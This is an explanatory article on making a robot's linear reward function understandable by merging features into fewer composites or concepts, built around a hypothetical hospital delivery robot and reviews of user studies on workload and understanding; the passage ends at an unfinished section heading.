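# Explaining a Robot's Reward Function with Fewer, Higher-Level Features

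## What a robot's reward function contains and why a long one is hard to explain

A reward function scores how good each state or action is for a robot. Engineers use it to give an objective to a planning or learning algorithm, which looks for behaviour with the highest total score. Very often the function is a weighted sum. A designer chooses quantities to measure, such as the distance to the nearest person or the tilt of a tray, weights each by its importance, and adds the results.

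People who teach robots, work beside them or supervise them have good reason to want to know a robot's objective. A weighted sum is easy to print but can be hard to explain, because the list can run past twenty entries, many of them in control engineering terms. An abstracted reward replaces the long list with a few broader features or familiar concepts. It has to be short enough for a person to follow and still agree with what the robot will do.

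### States, actions and the weighted sum

A hypothetical robot carries meals and medicines through a hospital. Its *state* is the situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed, the tilt of its tray, and the positions of the people around it. An *action* is something it can do next, such as braking or turning left. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one trip from the kitchen to a ward. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in any state it might meet, including states it has not yet reached.

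A *raw feature* is one measured quantity in the robot's own reward function, and its *weight* is the number that says how much, and in which direction, that feature counts. With φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s and w for the list of weights, the usual definition, which Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, also adopt, is

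R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The score of a trajectory τ is the sum of the scores of its states. This equals w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) contains each feature's total over the trajectory. The weights express trade-offs between features, so only their proportions matter. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that multiplying every weight by ten changes no decision.

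Features already leave out much of the raw data about a robot's trajectory. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Each moment of a trajectory consists of 109 numbers, which give the joint angles, positions and rotations of the arm and the objects. The reward uses four features computed from these numbers: the horizontal distance to a laptop, the horizontal distance to a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

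The sum is linear, but a single feature can contain a fair amount of arithmetic. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) describes a robot that learns to move among pedestrians. The robot's comfort penalty is the fraction by which it has entered someone's personal space, multiplied by one plus its speed as a share of its maximum. With a person at half the comfort distance, the feature is 0.5 when the robot stands still and 1.0 at full speed. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards partly on the ground that designers can put nonlinear calculations inside the features and keep a sum that people can read.

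The hospital robot's reward has eight raw features. Its designers make them comparable by standardising each one, which means subtracting its average over ordinary deliveries and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of +1 for route length means the route is one standard deviation longer than average. The table gives the weights and invented feature values for two ways of reaching the same ward.

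| Raw feature | Weight | Main corridor | Service corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to people | −5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Speed near people | −3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tray tilt | −4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | −2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Route length | −2 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Stops | −1 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Battery use | −1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Door contacts | −1 | 0 | +1.0 |

Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives −5.0 for the main corridor and −0.5 for the service corridor, so the robot takes the service corridor. Every weight is negative because the robot should keep every feature low. A feature below its usual level therefore raises the score.

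Unless the terms of a reward are standardised, their weights can be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) lists a reward with 23 weighted terms in their original units. The largest weight, −10, is on the squared error in body height. If the robot sinks ten centimetres below its target, that term subtracts only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 from the reward. Matching the commanded forward speed exactly, at a weight of 5, adds 5. Anyone who ranked the terms by weight would put body height first and badly misjudge the robot. The smallest weight, −0.0000002, is on squared joint accelerations, and it is tiny mainly because their values are huge.

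### Where the features come from

Engineers choose most of the features in such lists, starting from what they want and working down to what they can measure. Shi and Knox describe this process for a car. The driver's wishes reduce to a few fundamental objectives, such as fewer collisions. A designer cannot reward "fewer collisions" directly, so they reward a measurable proxy, such as low peak acceleration or jerk. An explanation has to reverse this process, because a passenger who reads only "peak jerk, in metres per second cubed" has to guess that the aim was to avoid collisions. Shi and Knox also note that many candidate variables are redundant, because one causes another and can stand in for it, so a careless list is longer than its objective requires.

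Handwritten feature lists also leave things out. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue that for most real tasks no designer can name every relevant feature in advance, and that a robot with a missing feature will misread people's guidance. A neural network can learn the reward directly from the raw state, but this takes a lot of varied data, and the features it forms have no names. Bobu and colleagues instead have a person teach the robot one feature at a time. To teach "distance from the laptop", the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, and the robot learns a quantity that falls steadily along that path. Such a feature is easier to explain afterwards because it began as an idea a person already had.

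Language models now propose features as well. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) reports that models working from a prompt alone did much better than chance but tended to produce many irrelevant features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports that a feature set can be wrong by omitting something relevant, including something irrelevant, or tracking the right thing at the wrong level. In its method, a language model edits the set after a spoken correction. When a user objects to coffee near a laptop, the model can add "laptop", widen it to "electronics" and drop a bowl that no longer matters. Widening "laptop" to "electronics" is a small abstraction, though it is meant to change the robot's behaviour rather than explain it.

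Some robots have no list of weighted features. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods in which a large pretrained model helps to evaluate the robot's behaviour, typically from camera images and an instruction. The model may return a probability of success or a percentage of completion. There are no feature weights to print, so anyone who wants an explanation in terms of features has to fit one to the model's outputs. Weighted sums are still in regular use, especially where a robot must learn what one person wants from a handful of examples.

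### Who needs the explanation

The case for explaining rewards is clearest when the robot is still learning its reward from a person, which researchers call the value alignment setting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this setting as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot has to infer it from what the human does.

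In this game, a good teacher considers what the robot will learn from her actions as well as how well they perform the task. In a navigation example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an expert heads for the place with the highest reward, and the robot learns little except where that place is. A demonstration that also passes through other rewarding places gives the robot a better estimate of the whole function. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) measured the difference in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. When the simulated human took the robot's current estimate into account in choosing her actions, and the robot interpreted them accordingly, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when she acted as an expert who ignored what the robot was inferring.

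The model assumes that the simulated human in that kitchen can work out the robot's estimate of the reward, but real people cannot see it. Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that keeping track of this estimate may be too much for a person, so the robot should report its current version. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) develops the idea into a two-way process in which the human teaches and the robot shows what it has learned so far.

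Merker and colleagues provide some evidence that naming a feature helps people teach a robot. Twelve people gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations after one of three prompts: a bare request, a view of the robot acting on what it had learned, or a sentence naming the feature it was unsure about. The learned reward improved only after the sentence, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, and got slightly worse after the other two (by 0.018 and 0.016). These changes are small, and the learning algorithm also gave extra weight to the named feature, so the gain came from the explanation and the weighting together. The sentence also always named the correct feature, which a working system could not guarantee. Still, the participants already knew all four objectives, and being told which one to attend to made their teaching more useful. It probably helped that "distance to the laptop" is easy to understand.

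Other readers need different information. A nurse who shares a corridor with the delivery robot mostly needs to predict whether it will give way. An operator in charge of a dozen robots needs to notice when one of them is trading tray stability for speed, and may have only a minute to do so while busy with something else. Sanneman treats the need for information as dependent on a person's role and context, and warns that complete information about a reward takes effort to understand. An abstraction that suits the operator may therefore be of little use to the nurse.

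### Ways to explain a reward, and the place of abstraction

Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of a reward function into two types. Feature-space explanations describe the features and their weights, while policy-space explanations show behaviour and leave the person to infer the reward.

Within feature space, the simplest option is to give the full reward, all eight rows of the hospital robot's table. A second option is to give a subset. Closeness to people, tray tilt and speed near people together hold 12 of the 19 units of weight, so an explanation could list only those three, but it would omit the penalty for long routes. The third option is an abstraction, which replaces the original features with fewer or more familiar ones and is meant to account for all the originals.

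Policy-space explanations also come in three kinds. Demonstrations are complete trajectories, such as the best and worst delivery under the robot's reward. Policy summaries show only what the robot does in a few informative states. One common test picks states where the best available action has a much higher expected future reward than the worst, so a mistake there would lose a lot of reward. The summary would include a visitor stepping out of a doorway but not an empty stretch of corridor. Decomposed rewards split the expected future reward of each action into its parts, so the nurse could see that braking scores well on safety and poorly on delay. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested a version of this, which it calls reward-decomposition bars, in an experiment with 124 participants.

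Sanneman and Shah give two reasons for choosing an abstraction. There may be too many features for a person to reason about at once, or the features may mean nothing to that person. The number of features matters because people have limited mental capacity. Sanneman and colleagues warn that a person who receives too much information may take in only part of it, or none, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that rewards with more features led to higher workload, meaning mental effort, and poorer understanding. Even a short list can be meaningless to the person reading it. For example, a nurse could remember three features produced by a neural network without understanding any of them.

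The skating robot's reward has both problems. Its designers sort the 23 terms under six headings, but headings such as "joint penalties" and "control penalties" are based on the parts of the machine. They help other engineers find a term, whereas a bystander would rather know whether the robot is likely to fall on someone.

Two operations produce an abstracted reward. One combines several raw features into a single *composite feature*, as when tray tilt and jerk become "rough handling". This shortens the list, and the result is readable if readers see the combined features as related. The other rewrites the reward in terms of *concepts*, which are properties of a situation that people already have a word for and that software can detect from the robot's data, such as "crowded corridor". Concepts need not match any group of raw features. Sanneman and Shah propose fixing a set of concepts in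 advance and using regression to find the weights that best reproduce the robot's own reward. Combining features helps when the list is too long, while concepts help when it is unreadable, and a real reward may need both.

For the hospital robot, the intended short form has four entries: risk to people, rough handling, delay and wear. Here are the two routes again, with the same eight products added up under these four headings.

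| Short form | Raw features behind it | Main corridor | Service corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to people | Closeness to people, speed near people | −6.5 | +6.5 |
| Rough handling | Tray tilt, jerk | 0 | −3.0 |
| Delay | Route length, stops | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Wear | Battery use, door contacts | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Total | | −5.0 | −0.5 |

The robot's choice is now easy to explain. It chooses the service corridor, which is rougher, slower and harder on the machine, because that route keeps it away from people. Grouping the products does not change the totals. Predicting whether the robot would choose a third route from the four headings alone is harder, because a reader would need a single value and a single weight for "risk to people". The reward function has separate penalty weights of 5 for closeness and 3 for speed, and the two features do not always rise and fall together.

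## Deciding whether to shorten the reward at all

Shortening a reward takes the designer time and leaves the reader with less detail, so before grouping features, the designer should check whether the people concerned need a shorter version. The alternatives are to print the full list of features, name a few of them, or show the robot's behaviour without describing the reward.

### What each option costs

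The full list leaves nothing out, but it takes the reader a lot of work to use. To predict which of two routes the hospital robot will choose, a person has to estimate sixteen feature values, eight for each route, then multiply each by its weight and compare the two sums. An engineer adjusting the weights needs those numbers and has a computer to do the arithmetic, but a nurse in the corridor doesn't need most of them.

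Naming a few features is quicker, but it can mislead. When the list has only closeness to people, tray tilt and speed near people, the main corridor scores −6.5 and the service corridor +4.5, so a reader correctly expects the robot to take the service corridor. In a quieter hour, the main corridor's values for closeness, speed near people and stops all fall to 0, the average. The service corridor still scores higher on the three listed features, by 4.5 to 0, but the full reward is +2.5 for the main corridor and −0.5 for the service corridor, so the robot takes the main corridor. The reader gets this wrong because the list omits route length, battery use and the other smaller penalties, which together favour the main corridor by 7.5. A short list is safe for questions about the features on it, such as whether the robot slows down near people, but risky for questions about trade-offs.

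A designer can also give a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed a decision. For example, if the main corridor had been quieter, the robot would have used it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares ways for a software agent to explain itself to a human teammate, including counterfactuals, decision trees, plain-language explanations and comparisons with similar cases. It reports benefits for counterfactuals and shortcomings for confidence scores. But each counterfactual covers only one decision, so conveying a whole reward would take a great many of them.

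Showing behaviour requires no technical terms, but how much it reveals depends on which situations the designer picks. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then compared its old policy with the updated one. One group saw no demonstration, while the others saw demonstrations in the same situation as before, in a random situation, or in one chosen to show the most informative differences between the two policies. The chosen situations significantly improved people's ability to tell whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. A supervisor could learn a lot from two short clips of this sort about whether last night's software update changed the deliveries, but she would still have to guess why.

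An abstraction keeps every feature in the account but loses precision. People may often not need that precision. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati argue that most questions everyday users ask about a decision-making system need only a simplified model that is good enough for the question. Their motivating example is a robotic chef that has to explain why it cannot bake a cake. Similarly, if a ward manager asks why lunch came late, "delay" and "risk to people" will probably answer her question without the split between stops and route length.

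### The full reward against an abstraction

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compares these options directly. Its experiments tested a broad range of explanations, for rewards with fewer and with more features, and assessed both workload and understanding. People generally did worse with longer rewards. Telling them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the reward information came with higher workload. Apart from direct information, abstractions supported understanding best. In the complex settings, abstractions also came with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

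People did not understand the abstraction better than the full reward, so these results give a designer no reason to shorten the list for a reader who has time and can make sense of the terms. The argument for an abstraction is that it saves effort and loses less understanding than the other shortcuts. It saved effort when the reward was complex.

Sanneman and colleagues later summarised the result as a good balance between workload and understanding. This conclusion is somewhat limited because they describe the abstractions as hand-crafted groupings of related features, and an algorithm or a rushed designer might group the features worse. In 2023 Sanneman and colleagues still considered generating such abstractions automatically an open problem, which they worked on using the information bottleneck method.

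Saving the reader effort matters more when they are busy with other things. The same eight rows can be easy to read at a desk but too much to take in on a busy ward.

Explanations do not always add to workload. Sanneman and colleagues cite some studies in which transparency lowered workload because people had better access to critical information, and others in which it raised workload or had little effect. They also draw on the multiple resource model, a theory that people have separate pools of mental capacity, depending partly on how information reaches them. If the theory is right, an operator watching a dozen camera feeds may be able to take in a spoken phrase but not another table.

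### Busy readers and larger teams

Sanneman studied some of these circumstances in experiments for the 2023 thesis, varying the number of features in the reward, the number of tasks a person had to do at once when the explanation arrived, and the number of agents sharing the work. Together, the results pointed to the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but the results also showed that a designer has to choose them to suit the domain, context and user.

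This warning has practical consequences for the hospital robot. "Rough handling" may be all a pharmacist needs to know about a tray of glass vials. A technician looking for the cause of a spill needs tray tilt and jerk kept separate, because they may indicate different faults, and so may be better off with the original table. "Wear" is useful to hardly anyone except whoever orders spare parts.

The experiments on team size are relevant to designing the robots as well as explaining them. Participants gave better subjective ratings to scenarios with more agents, and Sanneman suggests that many agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated ones. The hospital could try this by assigning meals to one robot and medicines to another, so that each has fewer things to trade off. The ratings are weak evidence that this would make the robots easier to understand,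 since people can like an arrangement without predicting it any better.

### When more explanation stops helping

Two earlier experiments, from 2019 and 2022, studied people who received more explanation than they could use. The 124 participants in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* had no background in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose 14 times which of four map quadrants to attack. Participants predicted each choice, then saw the agent's actual choice and their group's explanation.

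One group saw reward-decomposition bars, which covered six types of expected future score, such as damage to an enemy fort. With four possible actions, one decision could have up to 24 bars. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that most affect the agent's calculations. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, who ran the experiment, classify saliency maps as explanations of the agent's input and the bars as explanations of its output.

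At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both explanations did significantly better than the control group, who had seen neither (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 such experiments). People who had seen only one explanation did not score significantly higher than the control group.

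The bars also helped people find a flaw in the agent. During training it took occasional random actions, some of which hit its own side, and it kept predicting penalties for such hits after it had stopped making them. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

However, no explanation consistently improved participants' predictions of what the agent would do. At three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, friend-or-enemy status, and the enemies' health, and chose wrongly. A participant in the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

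Too little information could also hurt. Everyone who saw only the bars mispredicted the same decision, apparently because they could not see how closely the agent was attending to its own health. At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly with no explanation. The researchers suggest offering explanations on demand, which would help people who need more information without burdening the rest.

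The bars show shares of expected future reward, not weights, so this experiment cannot establish how many features a reward can have before it needs shortening. It does show that a fuller explanation can help a person describe an agent better but make them worse at predicting some of its decisions.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found that an explanation can help people who are watching a robot but slow them down when they are working with it. Their software robot gathered materials and crafted parts in Minecraft for an 89-piece house that a human player had to build. In the first experiment, 48 people only watched and answered questions every two minutes. A short phrase stating the current output of the robot's policy and a decision tree showing the policy itself both helped them understand the robot's decisions, but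 only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people worked with the robot to build the house as quickly as possible. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers call novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations, and even longer when the display covered the robot's guess about their actions as well as its own policy.

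The trees had only two levels of questions and four outcomes each, so even a fairly small explanation distracted people who already knew the job. Participants still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. A designer who relied only on these ratings would have chosen the tree and slowed the experts down.

This result may not apply to rewards, because Paleja and colleagues explained a policy, did not systematically vary the size of the explanations, and divided novices from experts after seeing how fast each person built alone. Still, a nurse who has worked beside the delivery robot for a year resembles the faster players, so the designers should at least consider showing her no explanation until she asks for one.

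### Naming only the feature in doubt

Two studies from 2026 have since tested a much smaller explanation, in which the robot, while a person is teaching it, names only the feature it is unsure about. In the first, Merker and colleagues identify that feature by how much its value varies across the person's demonstrations. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright produces similar tilt values every time. If the same person passes the laptop at very different distances, the robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was concentrating on the cup.

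What counts as a wide spread differs between features, so the method compares each feature's spread with its spread in simulated demonstrations, some that optimise the feature and some that ignore it. It then selects the most probable set of neglected features. A language model helps rule out irrelevant candidates, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then asks for new demonstrations in a sentence that names what it is unsure about.

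In the experiment with the real arm, the sentence naming a feature was the only one of the three prompts that improved the learned reward. This improvement depended on the learning algorithm giving extra weight to the named feature. Without that weighting, the change in reward after an explanation went from +0.021 to −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The sentence did change what people attended to, as nearly all of those who received it reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas people who had watched the robot often picked the wrong one.

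Workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.48). The average score on the NASA TLX questionnaire was 25.6 with the sentence, 28.1 with the bare request and 28.3 after a view of the robot's behaviour. Merker and colleagues had expected a reduction, but they point out that everyone had to push the same arm through the same movement the same number of times in all three conditions. Preferences were split. Five people liked the sentence best, five liked watching the robot and two liked the bare request. Some who preferred watching said it gave them a concrete path to correct.

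*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the second study, removed the physical work. It starts from the same diagnosis of what the demonstrations missed, but the robot then shows two simulated trajectories and asks which is better. The method also corrects the robot's starting estimate of the reward by keeping what the demonstrations taught about well-covered features, discarding what they seemed to imply about neglected ones, and setting the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case.

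Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions: with the corrected estimate, with a sentence naming the feature in doubt, with both, and with neither. The estimate and the sentence each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each made the other more effective. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, and this time it significantly reduced workload (p = 0.002). The corrected estimate, which participants did not see, made no difference to workload.

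Naming a feature thus made a mostly mental task less demanding and had no detectable effect on a physical one. This reading is tentative because each study had twelve people, but it fits the scores for physical demand, which were 31.7 for people who guided the arm after an explanation and 3.8 for people who answered questions after one.

The second study also showed a weakness of naming so little. In simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the benefit of the sentence peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the answers gave the robot no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Some real participants had a similar difficulty. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without direction. Participants' rankings again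 showed no significant preference for the explanations.

A three-row list for the hospital robot has the same fault, since it draws attention to some features and hides what the robot trades them against. An abstraction might do better because it includes all the trade-offs, but neither study tested one. In both, the robot named single raw features, and it always named the right one. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly flagged a feature that the person had taught well, it discarded good information and started from a worse estimate.

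### A decision rule for the hospital robot

The evidence favours showing people the full reward by default and shortening it only for those who cannot use the full version. For each reader, the hospital's designers can use the first line that fits.

1. **The reader already predicts the robot well and is busy.** Show nothing unless she asks. This covers the nurse who has shared a corridor with the robot for a year.
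2. **The reader has one specific question.** Answer that question only. For a nurse who wants to know why the robot went the long way round, say that it would have taken the main corridor if it had been quieter. For a porter who is teaching it to carry soup, name the feature it is unsure about. For a supervisor checking an update, show the old and new behaviour in a situation where they differ.
3. **The reader needs the whole reward, understands the raw features and has time to study them.** Give her all eight rows. This covers the engineer and the technician.
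4. **The reader needs the whole reward but lacks the time or the vocabulary for eight rows.** Give her an abstraction, and keep the full table available on request.

The rule sets no maximum number of features, because eight may be manageable for one operator and too many for another. If the designers are unsure whether an operator belongs on the third line or the fourth, they can show her the full table first, describe the quiet hour, and ask which corridor the robot will take. If she answers correctly and without much effort, they can leave the table as it is. An operator who is in charge of a dozen robots and has only a minute to spare between other tasks probably belongs on the fourth line.

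## Combining correlated or low-level features into composite features

An operator with a dozen robots and only a minute available needs a shorter list of features. The most direct way to shorten the list is to merge raw features into composites. Sanneman and Shah suggest merging features but do not say how.

A workable procedure has six steps: putting the features on a common scale, making them all point the same way, proposing groups, choosing a formula for each composite, fitting its weight, and naming it. Much of the evidence on how to do this comes from decision analysis, which helps organisations choose between options by weighting a list of objectives. Decision analysts also end up with overlong lists, and they have studied how a list's length affects people's judgement.

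### Scale and sign

The hospital robot's features are already standardised. To convert a weight from the original units, a designer multiplies it by the feature's standard deviation. If the robot loses 0.05 points for each extra metre of route, and route length has a standard deviation of 40 metres, the new weight is −0.05 × 40 = −2. Decision analysts use a version of this rule in which an attribute's weight must increase with the range of its outcomes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that people adjusted their weights by less than the rule requires when the range changed. Readers of a robot's reward are unlikely to do better, so the designers should make the conversion for them.

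In the sign step, which looks cosmetic, the designers flip features where necessary so that increasing any of them always lowers the score, or always raises it. The hospital robot's eight features are all penalties, so they need no flipping. If the reward also increased with speed, the designers would relabel that feature "slowness" and change the sign of its weight.

After this step, a positive correlation between two features means that they tend to get better and worse together, and a negative correlation means that the robot usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Before the step, a correlation of 0.9 could mean either.

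### Proposing groups

Designers can group features using their knowledge of the task or correlations in logged deliveries, and the two methods often produce different groups. Long routes drain the battery, so a correlation analysis of the robot's logs would group route length with battery use. The hospital's short form separates them, under "delay" and "wear", because a patient waiting for lunch cares about route length and only the maintenance staff care about the battery.

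In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues give several reasons why two objectives may be strongly correlated. They may overlap, like a lake's ecological quality and its water quality. One may be a means to the other, like cutting the phosphorus that enters a lake to prevent algal growth. Or they may share a cause, as when badly maintained sewers both collapse and leak into the groundwater. Overlapping features are the safest to merge, since people already think of them as one thing. Features with a shared cause are riskier to merge, because they stay correlated only as long as that cause persists.

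One of their case studies shows that objectives can be strongly correlated even when they measure very different things. Planners near Zürich compared 13 options for a wastewater system on many objectives, 18 of which entered the correlation analysis. Of the 153 pairs, 15 had correlations stronger than 0.8. Four objectives were correlated at 0.9 or above with one another: the private land that households would have to give up, structural failures of the drains, the capacity of the drains, and infections from direct contact with wastewater. These four were correlated because the planners had assembled the options from packages of measures, so an option that did well on one objective tended to do well on the others.

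Features in a robot's logs can also correlate by accident. If the hospital's longest corridor is also its busiest, route length will correlate with closeness to people, and the correlation will reflect the building more than the robot's objective. Marttunen and colleagues found it difficult to decide from the statistics alone which objectives to keep, and they recommend treating a correlation as a starting point for discussion.

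For the hospital robot, it makes sense to draft the groups from domain knowledge and then check them against the correlations. The people who will read the groups also need to check them, because a grouping can be statistically useful and still look wrong. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives a medical example in which filing "other insomnia" under "anxiety" might improve predictions of a patient's psychiatric outcomes but would not make sense to a clinician. In the paper's method, a person accepts or rejects each feature that the software proposes for a named group.

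### A formula that loses nothing

The designers now have to say how closeness to people and speed near people become one number. The exact answer is a weighted average that uses the robot's own weights. For any group of features xᵢ whose weights wᵢ share a sign, let

c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with weight W = w₁ + w₂ + …

Multiplying W by c gives the sum of the original products, so the total reward does not change. "Risk to people" becomes (5 × closeness + 3 × speed near people) / 8, with a weight of −8. In the main corridor its value is (5 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.81, and −8 × 0.81 gives −6.5, the same as in the original table.

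This works for any grouping of features in a linear reward, even if the features are uncorrelated or unrelated. A composite feature like "closeness to people and door contacts" would be just as exact, so perfect agreement with the robot's reward is not evidence that a group makes sense.

Even a composite feature that preserves the reward exactly hides information from the reader. Suppose the robot passes a visitor at slightly less than its usual distance (closeness +0.5) but much more slowly than usual (speed near people −0.7). The formula gives a slightly higher risk than usual, since (5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.7) / 8 = +0.05. A nurse who knows only the composite's heading and weight can't work this out, because the coefficients 5 and 3 are kept inside the software. She also can't tell whether the robot will lower its risk score by moving away or by slowing down.

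### What a plain average costs

A reader who sees only the heading "risk to people" will probably assume that its two parts are equally important. Some designers will weight them equally on purpose, because "the average of closeness and speed" is easier to explain than a formula with a 5 and a 3 in it. The table compares the exact composites with plain averages for the two routes. Both versions use the weights −8, −6, −3 and −2.

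| Short form | Main corridor, exact | Main corridor, plain average | Service corridor, exact | Service corridor, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to people | −6.5 | −6.0 | +6.5 | +6.0 |
| Rough handling | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Delay | +1.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.75 |
| Wear | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | −5.0 | −5.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The service corridor still comes out best under the plain averages. These averages are exact for wear, slightly wrong for risk and badly wrong for delay, and a short derivation shows why.

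Take two standardised features x and y, each with a variance of 1, with weights a and b and a correlation of ρ. Let m be their plain average, (x + y) / 2. The reward from the pair can be rewritten as

ax + by = (a + b) × m + ((a − b) / 2) × (x − y)

The first term depends only on the average. The second depends only on the difference between the features. When two features have the same variance, their sum and their difference are uncorrelated, so knowing m is no help in predicting the second term with a straight-line fit. The best weight for the composite is therefore a + b, and the second term is the error. Its variance is

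(a − b)² / 4 × 2(1 − ρ) = (a − b)²(1 − ρ) / 2

out of a total variance of a² + b² + 2ρab. Three cases show how the formula behaves.

| Weights | Correlation | Unexplained variance | Total variance | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 61 | 0.3% |
| 5 and 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 34 | 5.9% |
| 5 and −3 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 7 | 46% |

The top two rows describe "risk to people", because changing the sign of both weights doesn't affect the formula. A plain average of closeness and speed near people loses almost none of the variation if the two nearly always rise together, and about 6% if they are unrelated, a loss many readers could accept.

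The error has two factors, the gap between the weights and the tendency of the features to diverge, and it is zero if either factor is zero. Battery use and door contacts have equal weights, so their plain average is exact regardless of their correlation. When features have similar weights, a designer hardly needs to check their correlations.

Delay is the difficult case because, although its weights of 2 and 1 are close together, the robot's longer routes tend to have fewer stops. If the correlation were −0.5, 25% of the variance (0.75 out of 3) would be unexplained. The designers should therefore use the exact formula, and they may be able to give it a natural unit. If a typical increase in route length adds about twice as much time as a typical increase in stops, the weighted composite can be expressed as minutes lost, which is easy to understand.

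The result extends to larger groups in which every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. The best weight for the plain average is still the sum of the features' weights, and the unexplained variance is (1 − ρ) times the sum of the squared gaps between each weight and the group's average weight. One feature with an unusual weight can therefore make the average a poor substitute for the group even when the other weights are equal, and the designers may do better to list that feature separately.

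The fifth step fits the weights with a linear regression of the robot's reward on all the composites together, using a sample of logged states. If the composites are exact, the regression should return −8, −6, −3 and −2, and any other result indicates a mistake in the code. If they are plain averages, the weights may differ slightly, because one composite can compensate for some of the error left by another. A designer who wants readers to be able to check the arithmetic can set each composite's weight to the sum of its members' weights and accept a slightly larger error.

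### Speed and motor noise

The third row of the table has the same high correlation as the first, but its composite loses nearly half the variation. Suppose the hospital adds speed to the reward with a weight of +5 and motor noise with a weight of −3. The motor gets louder as the robot goes faster, and the correlation between the two features is 0.9. A program that merged all features correlated above 0.8 would combine these into one, which the designers might call "activity", with a weight of 5 − 3 = +2.

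The robot's reward has two strong, opposing terms, but an operator who reads this will conclude that the robot mildly favours activity. The composite also gives wrong predictions as soon as speed and noise stop varying together. If the hospital fits quieter wheels that cut noise by one standard deviation at the same speed, the robot's reward rises by 3. The composite falls by half a unit, so the short form predicts that the reward will drop by 1.

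The percentage is high partly because the total variance is small. On ordinary trips, the reward for speed and the penalty for noise nearly cancel, so the variance is 7, whereas two penalties of the same sizes would give 61. Much of the remaining variance comes from the difference between the two features, which is lost when they are averaged.

Relabelling noise as "quietness", with a weight of +3, does not help. Quietness has a correlation of −0.9 with speed, and the plain average of the two leaves 54% of the variance in the reward unexplained. A composite of five parts speed minus three parts noise would match the robot's reward exactly, but no ordinary word describes it.

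The sign step at least exposes the problem, because the correlation now shows up as negative. Marttunen and colleagues say a strong negative correlation between objectives indicates a critical trade-off, where the choice of weights can change which option ranks first. They recommend showing such pairs explicitly to decision makers, such as cost and drainage capacity in the wastewater case, which had a correlation of −0.9. The explanation of the robot's reward should likewise give speed and quietness a line each.

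### Weights that the data cannot separate

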